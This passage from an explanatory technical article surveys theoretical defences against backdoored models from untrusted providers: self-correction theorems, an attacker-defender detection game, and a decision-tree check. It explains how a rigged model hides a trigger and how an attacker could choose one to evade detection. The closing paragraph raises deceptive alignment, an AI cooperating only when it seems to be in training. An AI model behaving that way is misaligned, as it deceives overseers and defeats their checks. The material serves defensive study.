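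With *n* inputs, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the canonical one if the delivered model is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. The ground truth must also be that close to a linear function on most inputs. To price cars to within 1,000 euros, the lender would need both gaps to be at most 2.50 euros, which is unrealistic for used cars. The provider can still control where in the permitted 1,000-euro margin the answer falls.

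A second version of the method prevents the provider from shifting the average answer for a chosen input up or down. The client compares the model with some labelled examples, estimates the bias the provider may have introduced and subtracts it. This works only if the ordinary noise in the labels is independent of the inputs, and the error still grows by a factor of about *n*^0.9, compared with about *n* before.

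### Curved relationships

A polynomial of degree *d* can also multiply up to *d* inputs together. With degree 2, for example, the effect of mileage on a car's price can depend on its age. The client now picks *d* + 1 points on a line through the input and fits a curve instead of a straight line. The number of questions grows in proportion to *d* and still doesn't depend on *n*, but the number of examples needed to learn such a polynomial from scratch grows at least roughly like *n* to a power proportional to *d*.

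The theorem requires the model to be close to the truth on all but a share 1/(20d) of the inputs, where d is the polynomial's degree. For degree 2, that share is 2.5%. Errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, where n is the number of input variables. With 20 variables and degree 2, that factor is 6,400, ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that steep growth is unavoidable if the client wants to recover the true polynomial's value at every input, because two polynomials can be almost identical on nearly all inputs and still differ greatly at one point.

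### Yes-or-no inputs

For inputs that consist of yes-or-no answers, the method produces a complete new model. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities (odd-or-even counts of "yes" answers). A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least some minimum τ. Short decision trees and yes-or-no functions that depend on only a few of the answers are Fourier-heavy.

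The client uses the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to find every parity with a large weight in the delivered model. It then discards the provider's weights and estimates new ones from its own labelled examples. The new model takes only the list of parities from the provider's model.

A dishonest provider can't change that list without making its model too inaccurate. Suppose the delivered model and some Fourier-heavy function each have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)². Their weights on any parity then differ by at most τ/3. A parity with a weight of at least τ in the Fourier-heavy function therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the delivered model, and one with zero weight has at most τ/3, so a cut-off of τ/2 separates the two groups.

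The lender's default classifier falls far short of this requirement. For models that answer yes or no, the theorem allows an error of at most (τ/12)². Here τ can't exceed 1, so the limit is never above 0.7%, while the classifier's error is about 8%. For decision trees that ask up to three questions, τ is 1/4 and the limit is about 0.04%. The theorem also assumes that all combinations of answers are equally likely, which isn't true of loan applications.

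The method is more promising for tasks with near-certain answers. If the ground truth is a decision tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of *n*, the client can build the clean model in polynomial time. Known methods for learning such functions from random examples alone take longer, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

### Why the ground truth needs some structure

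If the correct answer to every input were an independent coin toss, the client could learn nothing about one answer from the others. It could do no better than store the answers it had seen and guess the rest. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that in this case, querying the provider's model is no more useful than collecting a similar number of labelled examples.

Knowing that the ground truth belongs to a simple class isn't always enough either, because the client also needs to know something about how often different inputs occur. Suppose a method could produce a clean model for every possible distribution of inputs by querying the delivered model. A client could then collect a large enough labeled random sample and run the method as if the sample were the whole population. The client would already know every answer in the sample, so it could answer the queries itself, without the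 provider's model. The result would also be accurate for the real population, because the sample represents it well. So a method that works for every distribution can't, in general, need much less data than learning from scratch.

That is why the theorems assume a particular distribution, in which all inputs in the permitted range are equally likely. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest building on them by finding structures common in real data and by using the model's inner workings as well as its answers.

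### Checking each input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a client that has the model's full description and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
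3. The attacker builds a rigged model that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the honest model on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the rigged model with the trigger, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* here is the VC dimension of the class of models. The defender uses the suspect model to label a random sample of inputs, trains a new model on that sample, and checks whether the two models agree on the input in question. Rare backdoors are easier to detect because the sample probably contains no altered input, so the new model doesn't learn the backdoor.

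For a backdoor that affects one input in a million and a class with VC dimension 50, the defender in the proof draws samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input, and the defender takes a majority vote over many samples. To bring the risk from unlucky samples below 0.1%, the proof requires about 1,250 samples, or 250 million unlabelled inputs. For a network with 70 billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 70 billion.

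Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class of models can be learned efficiently, an efficient defence exists for it too. They also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for programs in general, because an attacker can make a program's workings unreadable.

Clients can check decision trees much faster by rejecting any input on which the tree asks too many questions before deciding. Suppose all combinations of answers are equally likely, the honest and backdoored trees each have at most 20 end points, and they differ on fewer than one input in 2²⁰, or about a million. If both trees decided the trigger within ten questions, they would also differ on every input with the same answers to those questions, which is at least one input in 2²⁰. So at least one tree must ask more than ten questions about the trigger. It is unlikely to be the honest tree, because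 a random input has at most a 20/2¹¹, or about 1%, chance of needing more than ten questions there. A client that rejects inputs needing more than ten questions therefore turns away at most 1% of ordinary inputs and misses the trigger at most 1% of the time.

The argument assumes that the trigger is random. A provider that could choose it might pick a rare kind of applicant whom the honest tree refuses by a long special rule, and leave that rule out. The rigged tree would then have no long path for the client to notice. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume instead that the attacker chooses the input but can't influence the ground truth. That is closer to the lender's situation, because a dishonest provider would choose its own trigger but can't control who repays.

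A defence can also combine correction and detection. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) defines one for batches of inputs that an attacker produces quickly. Against each attacker, the defender must either answer most of the inputs in such batches correctly or flag the batches at a different rate from natural batches.

Hidden behaviour may also arise without anyone planting it. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when subtle cues indicate that it is in training. The trigger isn't random in that case either, and training a new model might reproduce the behaviour, since training caused it. They see more promise in defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree check does. They also suggest giving the defender information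 about how the model was made, such as its training data and a record of its training.
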